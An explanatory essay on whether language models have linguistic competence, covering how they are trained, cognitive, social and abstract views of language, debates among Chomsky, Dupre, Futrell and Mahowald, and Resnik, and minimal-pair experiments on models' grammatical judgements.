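# Do Language Models Understand Language? Mental, Social and Abstract Accounts of Linguistic Competence

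## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands language?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models and converse fluently on almost any subject. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree sharply about whether these models understand the language they produce. Long before such systems existed, Descartes thought that no machine could ever respond sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) think language models challenge this claim, and they trace much of the current debate to unresolved disagreements about what language and thought are.

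Some people locate a language in a speaker's mind, some in the practice of a community, and some in an abstract system comparable to arithmetic. Each view implies a different idea of what a competent speaker must have, so two people can agree on every word a chatbot has produced and still differ over whether it knows English. Suppose a visitor to a company's website asks its chatbot about a locked cabinet, and the chatbot writes, "The keys to the cabinet are at reception. I promise to hold them until Friday." How one interprets that reply depends a good deal on what one thinks English is.

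### How engineers make a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This probability is written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), where the bar means "given". After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

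The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Training runs the network over real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, over billions of steps. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for 0.9. The dominant design, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention, which lets the model weigh all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, the model can use "keys" as well as the closer word "cabinet".

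Engineers call this stage pretraining. According to Millière and Buckner, it often uses trillions of words from websites, books and articles, along with computer code. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since a question in a document can be part of a list.

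Posttraining turns the base model into a chatbot. Engineers first train it further on prompts paired with suitable replies, which teaches it the form of a conversation. Then they use human judgement, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, breaks this method into three stages. First, people rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Next, engineers use those rankings to train a separate reward model to give any reply a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model further with the scores as feedback, adjusting its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

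The models in use in late 2026 learn from more than this. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* listed images, audio and video in the pretraining data alongside text and code, and reinforcement learning data in the posttraining. Anthropic's model reports (2026) describe Claude models that accept images as well as text, and mention training exercises in which an automated system graded the model's code. This is learning by trial and error, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever led to success. So the phrase "trained only on text", on which arguments about understanding often rely, strictly describes a base model pretrained on nothing but text, not the Gemini and Claude models the public uses.

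### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner argue that a model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Many people reason that because a language model learned to predict text, it does nothing else, and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They add that it overlooks posttraining, which optimises the model for things other than next-token prediction.

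Their earlier survey makes a good comparison with a piano, which is a collection of hammers that strike strings. That description is true, but it would be silly to conclude from it that a piano cannot produce harmony. The same reasoning would show that brains cannot think, because brain activity is neurons firing. In each case the question is what the parts do when they are organised in a particular way, and the low-level description leaves that out.

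*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) grants that engineers use next-token prediction to build and evaluate the models, but holds that describing them only in those terms loses important explanations of how they behave. The chatbot's "are" is an example. Next-token prediction produced "are", but it would have produced "is" had the network been different, so explaining why the correct verb came out requires looking at what the network learned.

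None of this establishes that language models understand anything. The data and the objective do limit what a model can learn, and Millière and Buckner accept that some limits can be worked out before training begins. For example, there are proofs in complexity theory that transformers cannot solve certain problems without changes to their design or to the way people run them. The argument from "it only predicts tokens" to "it cannot understand" would succeed if it came with a similar proof about understanding. Without one, sceptics and enthusiasts both have to examine the trained model. It also helps to check the training data, because a model that produces plausible chess moves looks less remarkable if it trained on thousands of chess games.

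*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models analyse language and literary texts, and compares two base models with their posttrained versions. The posttrained versions could do far more of the analysis than the base models, which could do almost none, whether people or automated graders marked the answers. The paper interprets the gain as a set of specific skills rather than general linguistic intelligence, because the posttrained models still failed with ambiguity, reference, literary style and questions that rested on a false premise. But base models are bad at following instructions of any kind, so they could fail a test of linguistic analysis even if they had learned a great deal about the language.

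### Competence, performance and understanding

Linguists describe that complication with the terms competence and performance. Linguistic competence is what enables a speaker to speak and understand a language, and performance is what the speaker actually says or accepts on some occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He wrote that a record of natural speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, and that the linguist, like a child learning the language, has to work out from it the system that the speaker has mastered. He identified competence with the speaker's knowledge of the language, which need not be conscious. People follow rules of grammar that they could not state, and their reports about their own grammar may be wrong.

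The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) describes two kinds of reason why performance departs from competence. Something outside language may interfere, as when the speaker gets distracted, is drunk or has a brain injury, or the sentence may overload the speaker's memory. Its example of overload is "Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day," which hardly anyone can follow at first reading. The sentence is built by repeating an ordinary step, putting one clause inside another. It means that car companies trust certain engineers, those engineers build vehicles, and the vehicles crash every day. Chomsky's followers say that the sentence is grammatical and that readers merely run out of memory. Other linguists doubt that a grammar should reach so far beyond anything people say. One of them, Fred Karlsson, found in a large survey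 of texts that clauses nested to that depth almost never occur.

A language model's performance can be a misleading guide to its competence, whether it succeeds or fails. A model may give right answers because the test questions were in its training data, or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the correct answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of ready-made replies. Language models do not work this way. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is not in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. The more serious suspicion is that they do well on cases close to what they have seen and badly elsewhere. There is evidence for this, since a trivial rewording of a task can make a model's performance collapse.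 But a failure can also mislead, if its cause is unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner conclude that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further findings can overturn it.

"Understanding" is a looser word than "competence," and the two overlap but are not the same. In everyday use, a person understands a remark if they grasp what it says and can do the things that normally follow, such as answering a question about it, noticing that it contradicts something else, or going to reception after being told the keys are there. A fluent speaker of English may not understand a sentence about tax law, and a tourist who knows ten words of English may understand a receptionist who holds out a bunch of keys. Researchers in different disciplines also use the word differently, so readers learn little from a claim that a model does or does not understand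 language unless the writer explains what would count as understanding.

### Three views of what a language is

The definition of competence leaves open what a competent speaker has, which depends on what a language is. In *Evidence and Formal Models in the Linguistic Sciences*, the philosopher Carlos Santana (2016) found that linguists study three kinds of thing under the name "language": psychological, social and abstract.

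On the cognitive view, a language is an internal state of a speaker's mind or brain, which Chomsky calls an I-language. "English" is then a loose name for many speakers' more or less similar states. Being competent in a language means having such a state, and what people say is evidence of what their state is like.

On the social view, a language is a community's practice, made of shared conventions or norms. A competent speaker is someone who can take part in the practice and whose use of a word can be wrong by the community's standards. The sociolinguist William Labov defends a view of this kind by pointing out that children who move to a new community before the age of nine grow up speaking its dialect rather than their parents'.

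On the abstract view, a language is a system of expressions and meanings that exists apart from any speaker, much as numbers do. Linguists who take this view try to describe which sentences are grammatical and what they mean, and they need not explain how the brain processes them. A competent speaker stands in the right relation to this system, though specifying that relation takes some work.

Santana is a pluralist, who thinks that all three deserve the name "language", but people who argue about language models often have one of them in mind without saying so. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that prominent linguists fault the models for lacking things, such as "deep structure" or "grounded meaning", that only the linguists' own theories require of a language. This criticism has some merit, but the paper's alternative, taken from the linguist Mańczak, is also a theory of language.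 It defines a language as the totality of its texts, and Santana notes that few linguists now identify language with the sounds and marks that they collect as data.

In *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) agrees with critics that language models are not good theories of human linguistic cognition, partly because no child learns to talk from 500 billion tokens of text, as GPT-3 did. But he points out that the critics are assuming a cognitive view of linguistics. He argues that a language model might still be a good scientific model of a public language, such as English considered as something people share outside any one head.

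The reply about the cabinet shows how much the views differ. On the cognitive view, the interesting word is "are". The verb has to agree with "keys", but a system that matched each verb to the nearest noun would produce "is", to agree with "cabinet". Researchers use sentences of this form to test whether a model's predictions follow the structure of a sentence or only the order of its words. One correct verb proves little, especially since "the keys to the cabinet" is a stock example in the research literature and may well have been in the model's training data. Someone who holds this view would want to know what inside the model made "are" more probable than "is", and whether it resembles whatever makes a human speaker choose "are".

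Someone who holds the abstract view starts from English as a system, in which "The keys to the cabinet are at reception" is grammatical and has a certain meaning, while the version with "is" is ungrammatical. The model's reply conforms to this system. The remaining question is whether producing sentences that fit the system is enough for knowing English, or whether a speaker has to grasp the system in some further way.

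The social view draws attention to the second sentence, "I promise to hold them until Friday." An English speaker who says this takes on an obligation, and the visitor may fairly complain if the keys are gone on Thursday. But it is unclear whether anyone here has promised anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that taking part in a practice with norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and it classes language models as tools that people use within such practices. It adds that rewarding or punishing a model for its moves in a language game would be meaningless. On this account the chatbot has promised nothing, and if the visitor has been promised anything, the company made the promise. The account is weakest in what it requires for taking part. A philosopher who thinks that a convention needs only regular behaviour and matching expectations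 would ask for much less than conscious experience, and would have to look at what the chatbot regularly does after producing the words "I promise".

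## If competence is a state of the mind, what would a machine need to have it?

Many who argue that language models could never know a language start from the cognitive view, usually Chomsky's version. They disagree about what a machine would need, though, and some of their arguments work only if the requirements are very strict.

### Chomsky's account of what a speaker has

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky argued that a serious linguistics must study the mental reality underlying what people say, rather than what they say. He therefore had linguists study an idealised speaker who lives in a completely uniform community, knows its language perfectly, and is free of the lapses that affect performance (the passage is quoted in a review essay in *Inference*). He took this speaker's knowledge to be a system of processes that generate sentences, rather than an inventory of stored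 items.

In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky called this system an I-language, where "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. It is internal and individual because each speaker's language is in their own head. "Intensional" is a term from logic, and here it means that an I-language is defined by its rules as well as their results. For example, the formulas (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 have the same value for every x but describe different calculations. Similarly, two speakers could accept exactly the same sentences and still have different I-languages if their minds built the sentences by different rules.

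Chomsky explained how people acquire an I-language by positing a language faculty, a part of the human mind that starts in much the same state in every infant. Hearing Japanese moves it towards one mature state and hearing Spanish towards another. He called the theory of the starting state universal grammar. How much that state contains is disputed, but Chomsky considered the faculty part of human biology, like the visual system.

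Linguists cannot observe an I-language, and speech is poor evidence of it. The philosopher Gabe Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, illustrates this with the word "cat". In Dupre's dialect, the rules of pronunciation let a speaker end the word with either a "t" or a glottal stop (a catch in the throat). Which one he uses depends on whom he is talking to, how formal the occasion is and how fast he is speaking. If he is imitating a friend's accent, he may use neither. Linguists therefore also consult speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable, compare languages, study learners' mistakes and look to neuroscience.

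### Three things one could ask of a machine

In a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what material. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, for example, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the tenth number by adding up from the start. Another breaks the tenth number into the ninth and the eighth, breaks each of those into the two before it, and so on. Both programs get 55. They compute the same thing by different procedures, and either procedure could be carried out by a laptop or a person.

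Someone who asks whether a machine has linguistic competence might mean only whether it accepts and rejects the same sentences as a speaker of the language. This judgement requirement concerns only what the machine computes. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) puts behavioural tests at this level, because researchers can run them without looking inside the model. Baroni (2021) requires only this when he proposes that linguists treat deep neural networks as theories that predict which sentences people will find acceptable. Chomsky requires more, because an I-language is intensional, meaning that the rules used to reach the judgements matter too. Ned Block's gigantic table of ready-made replies, suitably filled in, could give the right verdict on every sentence of reasonable length without having any rules.

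The structure requirement adds that the machine must reach its verdicts through an internal system that builds hierarchical structure, with phrases inside phrases. To arrive at the "are" in the chatbot's reply this way, it must treat "the keys to the cabinet" as a single phrase whose main noun is "keys". A stricter version requires the machine to build the same structures that human speakers build.

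Under the faculty requirement, a machine must have the human language faculty itself. Whether it does depends on where the machine came from as well as what it does and, if the faculty is a biological organ, on what the machine is made of.

Marr's levels do not fit language as neatly as they fit Fibonacci numbers. Linguists describe rules and structures, but Dupre still puts linguistics at the computational level because it leaves out the steps a brain takes in real time. *ULTRA*, a theory of how people parse sentences, likewise equates competence with the computational level and performance, roughly, with the algorithmic one. But it treats the bracketing of words into phrases as a product of real-time parsing rather than part of competence. If that is right, the structure requirement is partly a demand about performance. Researchers even disagree about what language computes. *Levels of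 Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts Chomsky's idea that language is for structuring thought with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that it is for communicating. A machine might do one of these without the other. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that neural networks blur the line between procedure and material.

### Dupre's gap between competence and performance

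Dupre argues against the hope that linguists will learn how human language works by studying engineers' systems. He assumes, with Chomsky, that linguistics is a branch of psychology. He supposes, generously, that GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could already hold a conversation when he wrote, could produce every acceptable English string and no unacceptable ones. It would then have learned a function, f_Perf, that generates the set P of acceptable strings. Linguists are interested in a different set, C, which contains the structures that speakers' minds build. They want to find f_Comp, the particular function by which human minds generate C, whereas any function that generates P is good enough for engineers. Nobody can train a network on C directly, because no one can observe the structures in it.

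Dupre thinks speech differs from competence by much more than noise. If ums and false starts were the only difference, a network that learned to ignore them would find something close to f_Comp. But he suspects that some of what people say does not come from their grammar at all. Speakers may learn "Alejandro said what?" or "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier" as exceptions, and a network trained on such sentences will treat them as regular English. Speech also leaves structure out. According to mainstream Chomskyan theory, "the team" occurs twice in the underlying structure of "The team that the millionaire bought lost", once as the thing bought and once as the loser. The speaker pronounces it only once, and nothing in the printed sentence marks the silent copy.

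Dupre claims only that there is no particular reason to expect a network to extract the human rules, not that it never could. He also makes his conclusion conditional on mainstream generative linguistics being on the right track. Other theories, such as construction grammar, stay much closer to the surface of what people say. For linguists who prefer one of those, the gap between performance and competence is smaller and the argument is much weaker. An obvious objection is that children also hear only performance, yet they become competent. Dupre answers that children bring innate, specifically linguistic structure to the task, while engineers rely on general learning methods. His argument therefore depends on a claim about innateness that many linguists reject.

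Even if all of it is correct, the argument bears only on the strict version of the structure requirement, not the ordinary one. A network that treated "Alejandro said what?" as a regular construction would differ from Dupre's ideal speaker, but it could still have a grammar, which might even be the better guide to English as people use it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks it premature to dismiss the models on these grounds, because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene in its internal activity. They don't have to rely on guessing from its output, as Dupre's picture of a system that merely reproduces behaviour might suggest.

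The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir raise a related objection. They argue that people sometimes get verb agreement wrong but have an error-free competence underneath, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reply that the distinction between competence and performance applies to networks too, because a network's internal states can contain information that a later stage uses poorly. They add that linguists have to infer human competence from performance as well, and may do the same with a machine.

 

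Whether the information inside a given network amounts to a grammar is then a matter for experiment.

### The epicycle argument

Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and described the planets' paths using epicycles, circles whose centres move along larger circles. With enough epicycles an astronomer can reproduce any path, so the fact that they fit doesn't explain why the planets move as they do. Futrell and Mahowald find a parallel argument in Chomsky, the linguist Andrea Moro and several others, who say that neural networks can approximate anything, so it is uninteresting that they approximate language.

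There is a theorem behind this. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. For any such function f and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a network

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region. Here A and C are tables of weights, b is a list of numbers, and σ is a fixed curve that the network applies at each hidden unit. With more units, the network has more curves to add together and can follow f more closely.

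The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. As *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) notes, it does not specify how large the hidden layer must be or how hard it is to find the weights from data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the same point against enthusiasts who infer from the theorem that a big enough network could learn to be intelligent. The point counts equally against the critics, because if training does not automatically find whatever function one wants, it was not guaranteed in advance that training on text would produce a system that gets English agreement right.

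Futrell and Mahowald give an example of a function that networks can represent but are unlikely to learn: whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. Changing any single digit reverses the answer. A transformer can represent this function, but a small change to the weights that do so gives a different function, so training seldom arrives at those weights. Networks therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. It took a long time to build networks that did well with English. In 2011, one that its makers considered surprisingly good wrote about "consistent street forests".

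The epicycle argument is stronger against the view that language models have made grammar obsolete. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) calls neural networks "universal mimics" and applies this view to software code. Programming languages have explicit grammars by design, and networks imitate code very well. If a network's success with English were evidence that English has no phrase structure, its success with code would be evidence that code has none, which is absurd. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes a similar reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi's proposal that language models should replace traditional linguistic theory. A network can learn to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, but physicists do not treat that network as a new theory of mechanics.

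These are good reasons to keep doing linguistics, but not to think that a network lacks competence. The epicycle argument starts from the premise that the network's behaviour matches a speaker's, in which case the network meets the judgement requirement. The argument gives no information about the network's internal procedure. A network that writes correct code may or may not have something like the programming language's grammar inside it, and finding out requires examining the network's internals.

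### "Flattened" strings

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with commentaries by other researchers. One of the most hostile was *Large language models are not about natural language*, by Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025). They argue that language models do probabilistic analysis of "flattened" strings of words, a method they trace back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov published statistics on the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They say the human mind instead uses a recursive function, one that can apply to its own results, to build hierarchical structures that determine meaning. For example, "The receptionist opened the cabinet with the keys" is one string with two structures. "With the keys" can go with "opened" and describe how she opened the cabinet, or go with "the cabinet" and describe which cabinet she opened.

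Bolhuis and colleagues accept that a language model may quack like a duck, but conclude that "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one." They rely on the structure requirement when they contrast strings with hierarchies, and on the faculty requirement when they object that models do not learn as children do and can learn languages that no child could.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, call the reasoning about strings the String Statistics Strawman. It has three premises and a conclusion:

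1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences by means of structural representations.
2. Language models are statistical models that learn from the surface statistics of strings, as Markov models do.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise language, understood as such a system.
4. So language models do not model language, understood as such a system.

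Futrell and Mahowald accept that language is a generative system and say that linguistic theory contains the best available description of human competence. They also accept that language models are probabilistic and learn from strings, though they think the comparison with Markov models is misleading. The Markov models in question predict each word from the few words before it, using counts from a body of text. Chomsky's 1957 example against such models was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", yet presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so a model that relied on counts would treat them as equally remote from the language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that this was a problem for the simple models of the time.

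They reject the inference from the premises to the conclusion. A system that learns from strings need not represent only strings. Human learners start from sound, and no one concludes that people can represent only acoustic patterns. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Suppose a grammar can make a noun phrase either from "the" and a noun, with probability 0.7, or from a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, with probability 0.3, and that every prepositional phrase is a preposition followed by a noun phrase. To build "the keys to the cabinet", the grammar uses the first rule twice and the second rule once, so the structure has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, before counting the choice of words. This is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which assigns probabilities to strings, as a language model does, and computes them from the probabilities of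 trees.

The reply refutes the claim that nothing trained on strings could have hierarchical structure. Whether any particular network has it is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald say. They think experiments have largely answered it in the models' favour, but concede that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. To justify saying "never", Bolhuis and colleagues would need to prove that current networks cannot build such structures, and the comparison with Markov's vowel counts does not prove this. Their demand that the structures determine meaning is harder to assess, because it depends on what it takes for a model's words to mean anything.

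### Resnik's aliens

The computational linguist Philip Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, objects to treating language models as "model systems" for human language, the way biologists use mice to study human disease. He does not deny that the models can do what speakers do. He goes through Marr's levels one at a time.

On the material, he thinks the case is hopeless. Modern networks came from a decision to stop imitating the brain and concentrate on optimising functions, and the people who build them take little notice of later discoveries in neuroscience. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences are large, but think some parallels remain. They cite vision research in which networks trained to recognise objects developed internal features resembling those in primate visual systems. For language, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep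 language models* reports three principles that brains and models share, but cautions that the two probably implement them differently, since a transformer processes in parallel much of what the brain processes word by word.

The main disagreement is about whether brains and language models use similar procedures. Futrell and Mahowald argue that hard problems have few solutions. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, but a system that uses language has to store words, cope with new sentences and work quickly, all at once, so brains and networks may well have converged on similar methods. Resnik doubts this because language, he says, breaks up into very distinct subproblems, unlike object recognition. Evolution has also produced different solutions to the same problem. Sharks, for example, find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins find it by echolocation. Scientists use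 ferrets to study influenza because they already have evidence that ferrets' lungs work like ours, and there is no comparable evidence that language models work like our brains.

Resnik then imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written within a year, become superb conversationalists, and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms there as in a human brain. Futrell and Mahowald like the thought experiment but draw a different lesson from it. They think people process sound, grammar and meaning together more than Resnik allows, which makes convergence on similar mechanisms more likely. They add that if dolphin scientists were given some sharks, they would learn a great deal about catching prey, even where the sharks' mechanisms differed from the dolphins'.

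That is true, but it is a weaker claim than the one Resnik attacked. We can learn from a system because it differs from us, but that difference is no evidence that it works as we do. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen. Resnik has the stronger argument on this point, and his ferret example sets a fair standard that researchers should establish that the mechanisms correspond before using one system to draw conclusions about the other.

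At the computational level, Resnik complains that enthusiasts for language models share Chomsky's taste for one elegant theory that covers everything, even though evolution produces untidy, piecemeal solutions. He adds that whatever a model computes, researchers still have to connect it to real-time processes in the many specialised parts of a brain. Futrell and Mahowald take this to be a repeat of his worry about procedure, and they agree that researchers should be explicit about which level their evidence concerns. Resnik is happy for psychologists to use language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable each word in a sentence is.

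None of this settles whether the aliens know English. Resnik describes them as superb talkers, and most people would probably say they know the language, whatever is in their heads. A follower of Chomsky could say that they have some other I-language, or none, and that "English" is too loose a term for science. Resnik's argument therefore applies to the strict version of the structure requirement and to the faculty requirement. A language model could fail both and still meet the judgement requirement.

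### Which requirements evidence can settle

Researchers can determine whether a model meets the judgement requirement, at least for a given range of sentences, by comparing its preferences with those of speakers on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in a feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. Speakers make mistakes and disagree with one another, so the fair standard is whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree among themselves.

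The structure requirement can also be tested, though the evidence is harder to get. Good behaviour is not enough, because a shallow trick may produce it. Researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes as a structural hypothesis predicts. Futrell and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough interpretation method can find structure that is not there. They also warn against requiring a circuit that follows a grammatical rule exactly, since no one would find such a circuit in a brain either.

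The strict version requires a machine to build the same structures that people build, so applying it depends on knowing which structures those are. If a model had no trace of Dupre's silent copies, for example, a mainstream Chomskyan would count that against it, but a construction grammarian would not expect to find such copies in people either. Which structures people build is still an empirical question, but linguists would have to settle their disagreement about it before they could use the strict version to judge a machine.

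Whether a machine could meet the faculty requirement depends largely on what "the human language faculty" means. If it means an organ that grows in human beings under the direction of human genes, no machine has it, and neither do Abbot and Costello. No experiment is needed to show this. A biologist who wants to study that organ may reasonably define the subject this way, but the definition then excludes machines without showing anything about what they can do. The phrase could also mean whatever starting state takes a learner from a child's experience to a mature I-language. A machine might have that, and one could find out by giving it roughly the experience a child gets and examining the result. Bolhuis and colleagues say that a language model can never be the real thing, which is true on the biological definition, but they have yet to prove it on any other.

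## What do experiments show about the grammar language models have learned?

Linguists test a grammar of English against the judgements of English speakers, who accept "The old snails died" and reject "Snails died the old". A base model instead gives every string of words a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. To find out whether the model meets the judgement requirement, researchers have to derive something like a judgement from that probability.

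### Why improbable does not mean ungrammatical

A string's probability under a language model is not a reliable test of whether it is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Length also lowers probability, since each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

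No probability cut-off can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones if a model gives even one ungrammatical string a probability p above zero. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most 1/p strings can have a probability of p or more. English has infinitely many sentences, because there is no longest one, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. A model could avoid this only by giving every ungrammatical string a probability of zero, but then it could not handle typing errors.

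Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out what the probability of a string does measure. In their account, a writer has a message m and either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

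The sum runs over every message and both values of g. The last term, P(m), is how likely people are to want to convey the message m, and it can outweigh the effect of grammar. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

Comparing two strings with the same message solves this problem. Suppose writers make an error with a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible. In the simplest case, a grammatical sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) · P(m), and the same sentence with one particular error has a probability of about (1 − ε) · (ε/K) · P(m). The ratio of the first to the second is K/ε, which doesn't depend on P(m). If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether it is about moons or crustaceans.

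### Minimal pairs

This is the reasoning behind minimal pairs. To test agreement, a researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, without asking it a question. Both verbs follow the same words, so the plausibility of those words cannot favour either. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", wrongly favours "is". A model that predicts each word only from the previous three also fails, since "keys" is four words back.

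One pair is not enough, however. "Are" might win simply because it is a common word, so researchers cross the number of the subject with the form of the verb:

| The model reads | "are" | "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| The key to the cabinets … | ungrammatical | grammatical |

A model that always favours "are" gets sentences with plural subjects right and those with singular subjects wrong. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets both wrong when that noun differs in number from the subject. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as passed only if the model gets both versions right, for example "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and "The farmers near the clerk know many people". Random guessing would pass a quarter of such items.

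Futrell and Mahowald present GPT-2's results on sentences of the cabinet type. GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after plural subjects, and did so in 79% of cases after singular subjects. People who have to supply the verb in such sentences get it right 85% of the time, so they make errors of this kind too. The results can also be compared by keeping the verb the same and changing the subject. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95% of cases.

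Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a far larger base model from Meta, both gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Linguists had already collected speakers' ratings of smaller sets of sentences on a seven-point scale. When speakers rated the two sentences of a pair further apart, the probabilities the models gave them also tended to be further apart.

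Then they pooled all the English sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by probability alone. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They tried raw probability and four versions corrected for factors such as sentence length and word frequency. None scored above 0.75. Their theory predicts this, because the sentences being compared no longer share a message.

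The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues have taken the same overlap as evidence against the models. They argue that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it, so a model that needs the comparison differs from a person. But the model computes the probability of each string separately, and the researcher compares the two to cancel out the effect of the message. Leivada and colleagues are right that nobody has found a simple formula that turns the probability of a single sentence into a speaker's judgment of it. Minimal pairs show that a model's probabilities are sensitive to grammatical errors, but they don't show that the model sorts sentences into good and bad.

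### Asking for a verdict

Researchers can ask a chatbot directly whether a sentence is grammatically correct. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this with 80 English sentences and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. On some constructions, the models' accuracy was close to chance. They also gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question, and tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence was.

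Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied within a year in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), which tested the same sentences by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs. According to Millière, the models scored at or near the maximum on most of the constructions. Both models and people were near chance on centre embedding, the nesting of clauses that makes "Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day" hard to follow. The differences in probability also strongly predicted people's judgements of the sentences.

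The same sentences gave opposite results, depending on whether the researchers asked the model a question or measured its probabilities. To answer the question correctly, a model must know English, know what "grammatical" means, and answer truthfully. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could know as much about English structure as any other model and still be unable to answer.

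In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan, who co-wrote the 2024 reply, points out that base models seem unable to judge sentences explicitly even though their probabilities track grammar. This is some evidence that the two abilities are separate. Base models become able to make explicit judgements after further training on quite small sets of instructions and answers, even if none of the examples is about grammaticality. Lupyan adds that GPT-4 was better than people at judging sentences by the standard rules. The poor scores of 2023 therefore reflect how those models answered questions more than what they had learned about grammar, and later models do not score so poorly.

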